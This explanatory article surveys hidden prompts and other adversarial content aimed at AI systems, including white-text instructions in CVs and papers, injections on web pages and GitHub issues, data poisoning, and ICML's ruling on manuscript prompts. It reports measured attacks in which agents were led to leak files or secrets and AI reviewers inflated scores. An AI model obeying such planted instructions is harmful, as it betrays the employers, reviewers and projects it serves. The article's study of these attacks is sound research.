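# Professional norms on content written to influence or mislead AI systems

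## What is adversarial content for AI systems, and why does it work?

Adversarial content for AI systems is text, an image or a web page that someone creates or alters to steer, mislead or damage an AI system that processes it. Job applicants, researchers, lawyers, marketers, artists and website operators have all produced it, and since about 2023 their professions have had to decide which uses to tolerate. The term *AI reader* covers any system that receives such content, whether it reviews papers, summarises documents, answers searches, ranks candidates, carries out tasks on the web or learns from the material during training.

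An employer might give a CV to a language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) and ask for the candidate's strengths and weaknesses. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) works through this case with two versions of one CV. The second version has an extra sentence instructing the model to ignore its earlier instructions and report that this candidate is the best fit for the job. If the applicant sets that sentence in white type on a white page, a recruiter who opens the file sees only the education and work history. The model still receives the sentence, because the software that prepares a document for a model usually extracts the characters and discards their colour.

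Web pages have far more room for this than CVs do, because they contain comments, metadata and header fields that a browser downloads but never displays. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems. About 70% of the instructions they found were in parts of the page that visitors don't see. An instruction like this is a *hidden prompt*, meaning that its author intends an AI system to read it and a human reader of the same document to miss it.

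White type hides the instruction from the recruiter, but the model would read it just as well in ordinary black type. The hiding therefore doesn't explain why a model would follow an instruction it finds in a CV, when a recruiter who spotted it would dismiss it and probably reject the application.

### Why a model follows instructions in a document

Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* compares a language model to a worker at a drive-through restaurant. When a customer orders a cheeseburger and large fries, then asks for the contents of the cash drawer, the worker refuses because they know who is talking and what customers get to ask for. A language model is much less able to determine either.

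The software around the model builds one string from the developer's instructions, followed by the user's request and whatever material it calls for, such as the CV, an email, or a page from a web search. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) describes this as little more than joining the application's prompt and the untrusted text end to end. The model processes the string as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the tokens that follow, one at a time. It has no separate components for carrying out instructions and storing data. Training has taught it to act on text that looks like a request, such as the sentence in the CV.

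*Prompt injection* is text that exploits this to make a model depart from the task its user or operator set. It is *indirect* when the text is in a document or page that the model is given to read, so the writer never interacts with the system directly. Kai Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), which argues that connecting models to outside documents blurs the line between data and instructions.

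Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database engine never treats the input as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that this fix does not work for language models because there is "only ever 'next token'" inside them, with no inherent distinction between data and instruction to enforce. The agency thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

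Before text reaches the model, the provider's software inserts tags that label each part by its source: the developer, the user, the model's own reasoning, or a "tool", which covers outside material such as a fetched web page. Training is supposed to teach the model to treat text under the tool label as information and never follow it as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the labels work. They took neutral snippets of web text, wrapped identical copies in each kind of tag, and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a given token. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only how the tags themselves changed that activity.

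They then ran the classifier on an ordinary conversation about gardening. With the correct tags in place, it gave the model's reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% after the researchers removed every tag, and 85% after they relabelled the whole conversation as the user's words. The style of the text had the same effect as the label, and outweighed it when the two conflicted. Indirect injection relies on a slightly different mismatch, in which text under a tool label sounds like a user's request. In that case, the classifier gave the text a probability of roughly 79% to 88% of being the user's on several models.

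This confusion affects behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. In a separate test, the injected text imitated a model's own reasoning. Rewording it to remove that style but keep the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. The second result is better evidence that style causes the failure rather than merely being correlated with it.

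Injected instructions are still far from reliable. They must first reach a model, which *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) identifies as the bottleneck, because a page that no search returns cannot influence an assistant. CVs and submitted manuscripts avoid this problem because someone deliberately gives them to the model. The model must then comply. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injection from its success, and the measurements support that distinction. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models processed web pages containing injections. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. In a much smaller test, Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, one assistant obeyed and three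 warned the user.

Attackers who keep adjusting their wording do better than that. Ye and colleagues cite tests from May 2026 in which a set of automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 25% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Both companies have since released newer models. Most hidden prompts probably have no effect most of the time, so a profession that wants to forbid them has to decide whether it objects to the attempt or only to the effect.

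*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) argues that the attempt is wrong because a web page's author has authority over what the page contains but not over the task a reader has set for an assistant. On this view, the applicant may describe their career in whatever honest terms seem best, but may not decide how the employer's software ranks the CV. The argument applies even if the trick fails or is done openly. It is less clear how it applies to a website owner who wants AI systems to stay away, because owners do have some say over who uses their sites.

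### Acting on a reader, acting on training

Indirect injection takes effect at *inference time*, when a finished model is answering a request. In tests by Greshake's group on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, the influence usually lasted for the rest of the conversation. The model does not change, so once the applicant deletes the sentence from the CV, the next summary is normal, unless the assistant has saved the instruction in a memory it consults later.

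*Data poisoning* happens earlier, before a model is trained. Someone alters material that a developer will collect for training, so that the resulting model learns something wrong or works less well. Some artists do this with tools that alter their images before they post them. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) described how Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich and researchers from Google, Nvidia and the startup Robust Intelligence showed that data poisoning was feasible. For $60, they bought web domains and filled them with images of their choosing, which were then automatically collected into large training sets. They also added sentences to Wikipedia entries that ended up in a model's training data. The more often something recurs in the data, the stronger the association the model learns. Tramèr's team found no sign at the time that anyone was doing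 this maliciously.

Poisoning is slower than injection and much harder to aim, but its effects stay in the model until the developer trains them out, and they can reach users who never visited the altered page. Injection interferes with a particular person's request, whereas poisoning acts against the developer who gathered the material. Much of the sympathy for artists who poison their work comes from the fact that developers often gather it without asking.

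Much of what people write for machines is not adversarial. Website owners supply page titles, sitemaps and structured descriptions so that search engines can tell what a page is about. Anyone can look these up, and they do not order software to abandon its task. Notices about reuse are harder to classify. Khodayari and colleagues counted 4,093 cases in which a page forbade AI systems to train on its content or reuse personal information, and in all but 12 the text also tried to override whatever the model was doing. The sentence "do not train on this content" is a notice, but adding an order to ignore all previous instructions makes it an injection, whatever one thinks of the cause.

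### From invisible keywords to hidden prompts

Hidden text for machines is older than language models. Early search engines matched the words in a query against the words on a page, so spammers filled pages with keywords coloured to match the background, which made their sites appear in unrelated searches. Google then began to weigh the number and quality of links to a page. Spammers responded with link farms and junk comments on other people's sites, as Bruce Schneier and Judith Donath recount in *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization* (2024). Search companies wrote rules against hidden text and *cloaking*, which means showing a machine different content from what a human visitor sees.

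By convention, a site can also use a file called robots.txt to say which pages *crawlers* (programs that collect web pages automatically) may visit. Compliance is voluntary. This worked reasonably well while most crawlers belonged to search engines that sent visitors back to the sites, but Khodayari and colleagues note that AI agents do not consistently respect robots.txt.

Chatbots that could search the web arrived in early 2023, and the old white-text trick worked on them. In March, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, added a line of white text to his online biography asking Bing to include the word "cow" in its output. Bing later generated a biography that said he had received several awards, "but unfortunately none for his work with cows". Another computer science professor, Mark Riedl, left a similar note asking Bing to mention that he was a time travel expert, and for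 a while it did.

Schneier and Donath mistakenly cite Riedl's note as an example of manipulating a model's training data, an easy mistake to make. As Willison explained at the time, Bing fetched pages during a search and pasted their contents into its prompt, so the note could affect Bing's answer without any retraining.

Narayanan and Riedl experimented on their own pages, and the results were public within weeks. Job applicants had more reason to keep quiet. According to Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, the technique spread quickly to résumés, where applicants used white text to deceive automated screening. It is hard to say how common this became. Khodayari's team found only 48 prompts promoting job candidates, but they searched the public web, where most CVs never appear. When reporters found hidden prompts in research papers in July 2025,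 Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* (2025) called them an obvious extension of the résumé trick.

### What the professions already had

Each profession responded to the problem with rules it had written for something else. Search companies were the best prepared because they controlled the rankings and had been penalizing hidden text for years. Microsoft added a clause to its guidelines for website owners. Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines* quotes the clause as forbidding content that attempts prompt injection on Bing's language models, with demotion or removal from the search results as the penalty.

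Academic codes of research misconduct did not clearly cover white text in manuscripts. The strict definition that US research agencies use covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and adding a line of white text to a manuscript does not fabricate data. Lin puts it in a lesser category, "questionable research practice", but allows that proven deception that changed an editorial decision might come close to misconduct.

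Lawyers owe courts a duty of candour, which bars them from knowingly misleading a judge. The duty was written with human judges in mind and leaves open whether misleading a judge's software counts as misleading the judge. Security researchers had a custom of telling the maker about a weakness, allowing time for a repair, and then publishing. Advertisers have to label paid promotion, and Greshake's group warned as early as 2023 that hidden prompts could make a chatbot deliver unlabelled advertisements. Artists and website operators had fewer established norms to draw on. No licensing body governs either group, and the one well-known convention that site operators shared, robots.txt, depended on voluntary compliance by the parties they now wanted to restrain.

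### Norms, rules, and how to tell that one exists

A *norm* is a shared expectation about conduct. A *rule* is a norm that some body has written down and can apply. Microsoft's clause on prompt injection is a rule, because Microsoft wrote it and can delist a site. The expectation that a crawler's operator will honour robots.txt began as only a norm, because site owners counted on it but had no way within the convention to enforce it.

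Written rules are the easiest evidence of a norm to find, but they can mislead, because a body may adopt a rule that its members ignore and it never enforces. Under Bing's clause, an offence "can lead to" demotion, but that doesn't show whether Microsoft has ever demoted anyone for it. Sanctions are better evidence because somebody has actually been penalised, although they reflect the view of the body that imposes them more reliably than the view of the profession. Public condemnation comes from whoever chooses to speak. Under Schneier's post about the research papers, one commenter wrote that people who evaluate papers by feeding them to a language model "deserve what you get". Another noted that publishers forbid evaluating papers this way, but doubted that the ban would excuse the authors.

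Excuses may be the most informative evidence of a norm, because they come from the people with the least interest in admitting that it exists. Lin reports that one author of a paper with a hidden prompt planned to withdraw it, and that another defended the prompt as a trap for reviewers who were improperly using AI. Lin doubts the second story, since the prompts consistently asked for praise, which a real trap would not need to do. But even a false excuse is evidence of the norm, because the author claimed to have been doing something else instead of arguing that researchers may secretly instruct an AI to review them favorably. Where people who hide instructions see nothing to excuse, and cheerfully explain what they did and why, the norm against it is probably weak, or their own community has a different one.

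## Who hides instructions for AI systems, and for what purpose?

The hidden prompts reported in the news mostly come from people who want a better review or a job interview, but those cases are a poor guide to who writes hidden prompts in general. In 2026, three research teams counted hidden prompts in large collections of web pages, software projects and résumés, and each found a different mix of authors and motives.

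### Website owners

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variations on an order to ignore earlier instructions. Many of the 27,860 matches came from pages that only discussed or quoted such phrases, so two reviewers checked the matches, partly in groups of near-identical cases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million pages searched.

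The team's total of about 15,300 is higher because it includes finds from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan servers connected to the internet. The researchers searched these services directly for the suspicious phrases, which is a good way to collect examples but can't show how common they are.

Site operators placed 78% of the injections on their own sites. Another 20% were in material that other people post on a platform, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, and 1.4% were in comments and similar posts. The typical author is therefore a website owner addressing the programs that visit the site. The reviewers sorted the injections by purpose and could give one injection several labels, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

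| Purpose | Injections | Hosts (roughly, websites) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting data from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting secrets | 13 | 10 |

Disruption mostly means ordering a model to produce garbage, such as random numbers or one word repeated millions of times. Khodayari's team classes this as offensive, though many of the site owners would probably disagree. Programs that collect text in bulk are among the main targets of disruption. One published example contains an instruction to return random numbers, followed by terms for anyone who trains a model on the site. The team lists that example under data protection.

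Most of the prompts for identifying bots are *detection prompts*, which try to make an AI system leave a recognisable mark in what it writes. The data-protection prompts divide almost evenly between personal information and copyright, but those about personal information appear on 1,501 hosts and those about copyright on only 357. Reputation manipulation includes orders to promote a product, write a positive review or cite the page as the authority on its subject. Orders to cite the page make up 542 of the 1,521 reputation-manipulation cases and come from just two hosts.

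The whole collection is similarly concentrated, with only 54 templates, each covering wordings that differ by a few words, accounting for 95% of the injections. One template, which asks for a story, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Another orders the model to repeat a fixed text indefinitely and appears about once each on 1,018 hosts, half of all the hosts in the combined data. The first template therefore looks important when counted by page but negligible when counted by host. Khodayari and colleagues prefer to count hosts when site owners place the text themselves, because one setting can add it to thousands of pages. They prefer to count pages on platforms where each advertisement has its own author. Neither count gives the number of people who decided to add such instructions, since many may have copied a template.

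A keyword search also misses reworded instructions, most other languages, text inside images, and pages that show an injection only to AI agents. It can also distort the results. The team found that 99% of the injections tried to override the model's task, but it had searched for phrases that do so. The search would probably have missed a page that only asked AI companies not to train on it, so the lack of such requests among the data-protection cases doesn't show how common they are.

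### Software projects

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, tried the keyword method on a month of material from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. After removing the output of AI review tools and text by project owners, they had 123 matches. Of these, 116 were false alarms, including ordinary English phrases and security reports that quoted an injection.

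Nakibly and Babo searched for hidden text in GitHub *issues* (bug reports or requests) and *pull requests* (proposed changes). Anyone with an account can usually file either, and many projects now use AI agents to sort issues and review pull requests. GitHub doesn't display text that an author marks as an HTML comment, but an agent that reads the raw file receives it. The researchers collected every public issue and pull request from June to September 2026 and added a partial archive of earlier activity and comments, for a total of about 142.7 million items.

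About 4.9 million of these contained hidden text, nearly all of it unrelated to AI. The researchers used two language models to narrow them down to 13,141. In 60% of those, all the hidden text came from a project template that GitHub copies into each new submission, so the submitter had not written it. The researchers discarded these, reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand, and kept 2,281 cases from 435 projects.

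That is about 16 per million items. Nakibly and Babo compare this rate with 13 per million on the web, but they calculated the web figure by dividing Khodayari's combined total by the size of the crawl alone. The injections found in the crawl itself come to about ten per million. The rates are only roughly comparable anyway, since one study counted only hidden text and the other only certain phrases.

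Only 43 of the 2,281 cases were attacks. In 19 of them, the author tried to steal passwords or access tokens from the agent. In 8, the author tried to forge the agent's decision, for example on whether a report should pass a check. In the other 16, the author tried to make the agent work for them, but 11 of those came from one account, which told any agent working on its projects to promote those projects first. Attackers often chose prominent targets. Nineteen of the 43 attacks were on projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic.

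Another 345 cases were defensive. Most told agents to leave a section for a person to complete, or to state which tool and model had produced the work. Traps made up only 4% of the defensive texts in the four-month collection, and three projects wrote 69% of those texts.

In 374 cases, the text steered what an AI system wrote. About 40% of these set the language, tone or format for a team's own AI reviewer, including 43 instructions to write reviews in Japanese. About 11% were plans written for an AI agent and deliberately kept from human reviewers, and 6% were promotional. One project had an instruction for every agent to add the project's promotional header to files, even in other people's projects.

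In the remaining 1,519 cases, two thirds of the total, projects were communicating with their own agents. Project insiders wrote 94% of the hidden text in these cases. To take a task in one project, an agent posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the agent with the earliest claim gets the task. The hiding presumably just keeps machine notes out of human readers' way, and it deceives nobody. Between June and September 2026, this use grew from 1.9 to 10.1 cases per million new issues and pull requests, while attacks showed no clear trend. But five projects produced more than half of it, so it is not yet a general habit among programmers.

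### Why the author and the victim matter more than the wording

Khodayari's team sorted injections by the instructions they contained. Nakibly and Babo define hidden text as an attack if it is meant to turn someone else's agent against the interests of the person or project the agent serves, regardless of who wrote the text.

Suppose a hidden note tells a project's sorting agent that someone has already reviewed a report and that it should pass. The note is an instruction to the maintainer's own software if the project's maintainer writes it, but an attack if the outsider who filed the report does, because the agent then lets through something the project had set it to check. In July 2026 an outsider tried this on a Microsoft project.

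Hidden instructions can be an attack even when the page's owner wrote them. The lead developer of one project hid an encoded instruction in its introductory file that told visitors' AI systems to buy a digital token. Nakibly and Babo count this as an attack on the visitors. They don't count it as an attack when owners plant a hostile instruction to test their own agent, because there is no one else to harm.

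Their own classifier's results show that wording is a poor guide to purpose. Of the items later reviewed by hand, the second language model, which had little information about who wrote them, labelled 1,019 as attacks. Reviewers confirmed 32 of these. Another 101 were commands that projects had written for their own agents. The model also missed 11 of the 43 real attacks, labelling them as attempts to steer an agent's writing.

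A victim-based definition is hard to apply because it needs facts that the text doesn't contain. The reviewers had to look up how each author was connected to the project and trace the projects' own markers to the software that read them. They dropped 502 markers because they could find no software that read them. The definition also depends on which interests count. A trap that makes an agent add robot emojis to the title of a contribution works against a contributor who wanted to conceal the use of AI. Nakibly and Babo call it defensive under a separate rule for traps, so the definition alone doesn't determine how to classify it.

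### Hidden text in résumés

An applicant's hidden instruction to rate them highly fits the definition of an attack, because the software screens résumés on the employer's behalf. To show how common this is, Nakibly and Babo cite *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ, dating from July 2019 to December 2025. Their detector looked for text a person would not see, such as tiny type or type in the background colour. A language model then judged whether each hidden passage was an attempt at manipulation or an accident. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

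The researchers' checks don't quite support their claim that this is a lower bound. About one in seven flagged résumés was a false alarm, such as decorative text or a leftover watermark. They ran a second, slower detector on 62,029 of the résumés. The first detector had flagged 793 of these, but hand checks imply about 724 real cases, even counting those that only the second detector caught. The researchers found no hidden text in 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged, but a sample that small can't rule out other misses.

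In over 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text held only keywords and similar material: lists of skills, invented experience, or requirements copied from the job advertisement. None of this is an instruction to a model. The study's percentages and counts imply that roughly 140 résumés, or about seven in every 10,000, contained an actual instruction. Duke University's announcement of the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), nevertheless describes the whole flagged 1% as containing hidden instructions.

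Hidden keywords were common before employers used language models for screening, because older software also matched words. The share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang's team suspects that publicity caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall, but tested neither idea. Kingery reports a sevenfold increase between July 2024 and November 2025, presumably in the number of these résumés, since their share fell over the same months. Explicit instructions may be becoming more common, though. They appeared in 9.5% of the flagged résumés in the more recent of the study's two datasets, compared with 4.3% in the one going back to 2019.

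Other estimates are much higher. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), reprinted from The New York Times, gives a figure of 1% from the hiring platform Greenhouse, but about 10% from the staffing firm ManpowerGroup for résumés it scans with AI. In a Greenhouse survey reported by Fortune (2025), 41% of US job seekers admitted using hidden text or prompts to get past AI screening. That is hard to reconcile with Greenhouse's 1% of résumés, unless most of those applicants did it rarely or understood the question loosely. Zhang's study deserves more weight because it examined the documents and published its error rates, although all the résumés came through one company.

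Even a hidden passage doesn't prove intent. Tianlong Chen, one of the study's authors, told Kingery that some applicants may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text, much like the GitHub contributors whose submissions included a project's own form.

Researchers could study these résumés only because hireEZ gave them access. Web crawls also can't reach manuscripts under review or documents in a court's internal system. The web figures therefore don't measure how often people hide instructions in the documents where a single reader's decision matters most to them.

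### What recruiters and employers do about it

Recruiters disagree about how serious it is for applicants to hide instructions for AI systems. Natalie Park, who recruits for the software company Commercetools, said in The Star's article that she rejects candidates when she finds hidden text, which happens almost every week. She wants people to present themselves honestly. Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, phoned an applicant whose hidden instruction he had found, and they laughed about it, but the applicant didn't get the job. Taylor said some managers see "a stroke of genius" and others see deceit.

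*The Invisible Font Résumé Hack Is Breaking AI Job Screeners* (MATR, 2026), a recruiter's column, instead blames employers for building systems that reward people who know how to talk to machines over people who can do the work. Applicants make a similar argument. A London consultant who had hidden an instruction in his résumé said that if agencies may use AI to screen him, he may use it too. Taylor's applicant said he only needed a first chance, because no human was reading the applications.

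Those complaints about automated screening are reasonable, but they leave out the effect on other applicants. In experiments with self-promotional text in résumés, Baxi found that the text helped most when few candidates used it, and that it occasionally lifted a weaker candidate above a stronger one. It can therefore hurt honest applicants, who had no say in how the employer screens.

Dartmouth's careers article *The new arms race* (2025) reports that some job candidates don't consider hidden keywords lying because the words relate to the job, while employers compare them to stuffing a web page with search terms. The candidates' defence works only for skills they really have, and they could list those visibly.

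Employers and their suppliers have mostly treated the problem as one of security. Greenhouse's and ManpowerGroup's figures come from their own screening, and hireEZ has built both of the study's detectors into its products. *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (Akdemir and Levy, 2025), by researchers at the job site Indeed, compares ways to protect models from manipulated résumés. *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), from the law firm Mintz, advises employers to check files for invisible text, keep people involved in decisions, question their software vendors and train their staff, but it gives no advice on whether to reject the applicant.

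No professional body governs job applicants, so each recruiter decides how to treat hidden prompts in résumés. Applicants' behaviour suggests that the norm against the practice is weak, since two of them defended it to a reporter under their own names. A third, who was hired after adding hidden prompts to her résumé, asked for anonymity because her employer doesn't know, and she evidently expected the employer to mind.

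Some employers hide instructions as well. Khodayari and colleagues found prompts in job application pages meant to detect applicants who let an AI agent apply for them. In one, the employer tells AI assistants to begin the application with a phrase that reveals AI use, and asks human readers to ignore the instruction.

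## How did academics come to treat authors' hidden prompts as misconduct?

Each recruiter decides alone what to do about hidden text in a résumé, but the organisers of academic conferences and journals can set one rule for everyone who submits a paper. Before accepting a paper, organisers send it out for *peer review*, in which a few other researchers read it, list its strengths and weaknesses, and often score it. The largest conferences on artificial intelligence now receive more than 10,000 papers a year. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Nature* survey in which over half of researchers said they use AI tools when reviewing, often against the rules. From late 2024, some authors hid instructions to those tools in their papers.

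### The affair of July 2025

In November 2024 Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, asked on social media whether people were getting harsh reviews from "LLM-powered reviewers", and suggested "hiding some extra guidance for the LLM" in their papers. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* says the trend may have started with his post. A paper posted the next month had a line of white text telling LLM reviewers to ignore all previous instructions and give only a positive review.

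Hidden prompts became news in early July 2025, when Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported finding them in 17 papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Most of the papers were in computer science. Their lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Peking University, the National University of Singapore and Columbia University. Ten days later, *Scientists hide messages in papers to game AI peer review* (Gibney, 2025) reported 18 papers, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries.

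Two authors whom Nikkei reached disagreed about the prompts. An associate professor at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the prompt inappropriate because it encouraged positive reviews where AI reviewing was prohibited, and said the paper would be withdrawn from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). KAIST said it had not known about the prompts and did not tolerate them. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended the prompts as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI".

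Other researchers were divided in the same way. The statistician Andrew Gelman told Wu (2025), in *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers*, that researchers who hide prompts are "cheating." Gitanjali Yadav, a biologist at India's National Institute of Plant Genome Research, wanted the practice treated as misconduct. Timothée Poisot, a biologist at the University of Montreal, at first thought it was brilliant.

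Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, searched arXiv on 7 July and sorted the prompts in 18 papers into four types:

| Type | Papers | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 10 | Praise only, in some cases with no mention of negatives |
| Acceptance | 3 | A recommendation to accept the paper for its contributions, rigour and novelty |
| Combined | 2 | Both of the above |
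| Detailed outline | 3 | Four named strengths to praise, and trivial weaknesses such as figure formatting |

Seven of the first ten hidden prompts used exactly the same words. Lin takes this as a sign that authors were copying from one another. The same search found none on four other preprint servers, which mainly serve biology, medicine, psychology and the social sciences.

Eighteen is probably an undercount. An author could include a prompt in the version sent to a conference, where it might influence the review, and delete it before posting the paper publicly. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) found signs of this when they examined the source files of 2.7 million arXiv submissions. Software builds each paper's PDF from these files, and authors can mark passages to be left out of the PDF. The researchers confirmed by hand that nine submissions had instructions to language models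 in such passages, possibly left over from peer review.

The same study lists 162 submissions under "prompt injection", but it counted them by matching a search pattern, which could presumably also match papers *about* prompt injection. Another 537 submissions contain phrases such as "As an AI language model", which suggest that a chatbot wrote some of the text but aren't instructions to anyone.

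### ICML compares the prompts to bribes

On 11 July 2025, ICML's organisers added a statement to the conference's *Publication Ethics* page. The statement classifies a hidden prompt as scientific misconduct if the author intends it to get a favourable review from a language model.

ICML had forbidden its reviewers to use language models to write reviews that year, so an author could argue that a hidden prompt would affect only reviewers who were already breaking the rules. The organisers answered that an author who tries to bribe a reviewer is guilty of misconduct even though reviewers aren't supposed to take bribes. On this view, the offence is the attempt to subvert the review, even if no model ever reads the prompt.

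A hidden prompt is closer to deception than to bribery, because a reviewer who gives the paper to a chatbot doesn't know that the author has influenced the chatbot's verdict. This difference doesn't make the prompt easier to defend.

The organisers learned of the prompts only after they had decided which papers to accept. A preliminary investigation found prompts in a handful of accepted papers. The obvious penalty was *desk rejection*, which means rejecting a paper without completing its review. The organisers judged this too severe because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably arranged their travel. Instead, they let the papers stay in, contacted the authors and reported them to ICML's Oversight Committee and Board. The statement contains no excuse for the papers and no fixed penalty for future cases.

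ICML's statement allows hidden prompts that are meant only to detect whether a reviewer used a language model. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) describe this kind of prompt, prompts that seek a favorable review, and a third kind that makes the model fail to produce a review at all. They don't consider the third kind malicious, since the author gains only a human reader. ICML's statement doesn't mention such prompts, and because they neither seek a favorable review nor detect model use, its wording leaves their status open.

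### Were the prompts traps?

The Waseda professor's defence starts from a real grievance, which is that some reviewers use chatbots to write their reviews. In February 2025, Poisot complained publicly about a review that still contained a chatbot's offer of "a revised version of your review with improved clarity and structure". Banning the practice doesn't stop it. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites an experiment at ICML 2026 in which 22.5% of the reviewers under a ban reported using a model anyway.

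Philosophy News' *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* interviewed an anonymous author who had hidden a prompt after an earlier paper was rejected. The author was fairly sure that a language model had written one of that paper's reviews. The reviewer ignored follow-up questions, and the editors didn't find a replacement. The author said that "nothing happens if no one breaks the rules" and compared the prompt to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals it.

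Lin doubts that authors hid these prompts to catch reviewers who use AI, because the prompts reward the author. A genuine trap, Lin argues, would give a neutral or absurd instruction, such as to review a completely different paper.

The interviewer made a similar point to the author, suggesting a prompt that asks for a risotto recipe. The author agreed that this would have been wiser, but said that a reviewer who noticed it could "easily step around it". That is a fair objection to Lin's example, since a review of the wrong paper would reveal the trap to the reviewer, but it doesn't justify asking for praise. A prompt can be neutral and hard to notice if it makes the model insert something the reviewer won't question, such as an invented citation, which the author or the organisers can then look for.

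When a hidden prompt asks for praise, an author who receives a glowing review can't tell whether a model wrote it, and has little reason to complain if one did. So the prompt doesn't catch lazy reviewers, and it may get the paper accepted ahead of one whose author hid nothing. The interviewer, who sympathised with the author, also conceded that the prompts give an unfair advantage over other researchers.

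The defence also works only where AI reviewing is forbidden. Since its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has given every paper an AI-generated review, without a score, in addition to the human ones. A hidden prompt there would interfere with a system the organisers chose to use.

### Did the prompts raise scores?

Lin cites an early experiment, published by Rui Ye and colleagues in December 2024, in which a long hidden instruction raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99. The prompts in Lin's fourth category are about as long as that instruction and share some of its phrases, so their authors may have copied from the research.

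The shorter prompts were much less effective. Collu's group took two papers that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had rejected and asked GPT-4o, then a popular OpenAI model, to review each of them five times. The average scores were 8.3 and 8 out of 10. With a typical arXiv prompt added in white text, the averages were 8.7 and 8, and the model still listed weaknesses. The crude prompt had little room to raise the scores because GPT-4o already rated the rejected papers highly.

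In a larger test on the same two papers, five of the prompts found on arXiv had no measurable effect. The researchers' own prompts worked much better. Across 26 rejected papers, the better of two such prompts raised GPT-4o's average score from 7.9 to 9.8. On two papers, the better prompt raised the average from 6.4 to 9.4 with OpenAI's o3, and from 7.2 to 8.2 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, once normally, once with an added request for high scores, and once with a request for low ones. The request for low scores made it possible to test the effect even on models that already rated papers generously. Human reviewers had given 43% of their ratings at "borderline accept" or above. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 94% of the time without any added request,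 so its rise to 100% with the request for high scores doesn't prove much. The request for low scores reduced that share to zero, which shows that the added sentence controlled the result. GPT-5-mini went from 54% to 100% when asked for high scores and to zero when asked for low ones. Scores from three open models barely changed, but those models also often gave scores that weren't on the form.

Keuper added the sentence directly to the text given to the models, so these results apply only when a hidden prompt reaches the model. In a separate check, white text in a PDF reached ChatGPT but not Google's Gemini web service, which apparently read the pages as images.

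A hidden prompt's effect also depends on its wording and on what the reviewer asks the model to do. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, tested GPT-5-mini on 1,441 papers. The widely reported prompt raised its average score only from 6.86 to 7.21, although hidden prompts had fully succeeded against the same model in Keuper's test. The difference may be because Zhu's group told the model to be critical and gave it reference papers for comparison. A prompt that asked for 10 out of 10 got that score from GPT-5-mini in 30% of cases and from the older GPT-4o-mini in nearly 57%. In Lin's own test, hidden prompts had no effect when the reviewer asked explicitly for critical comments.

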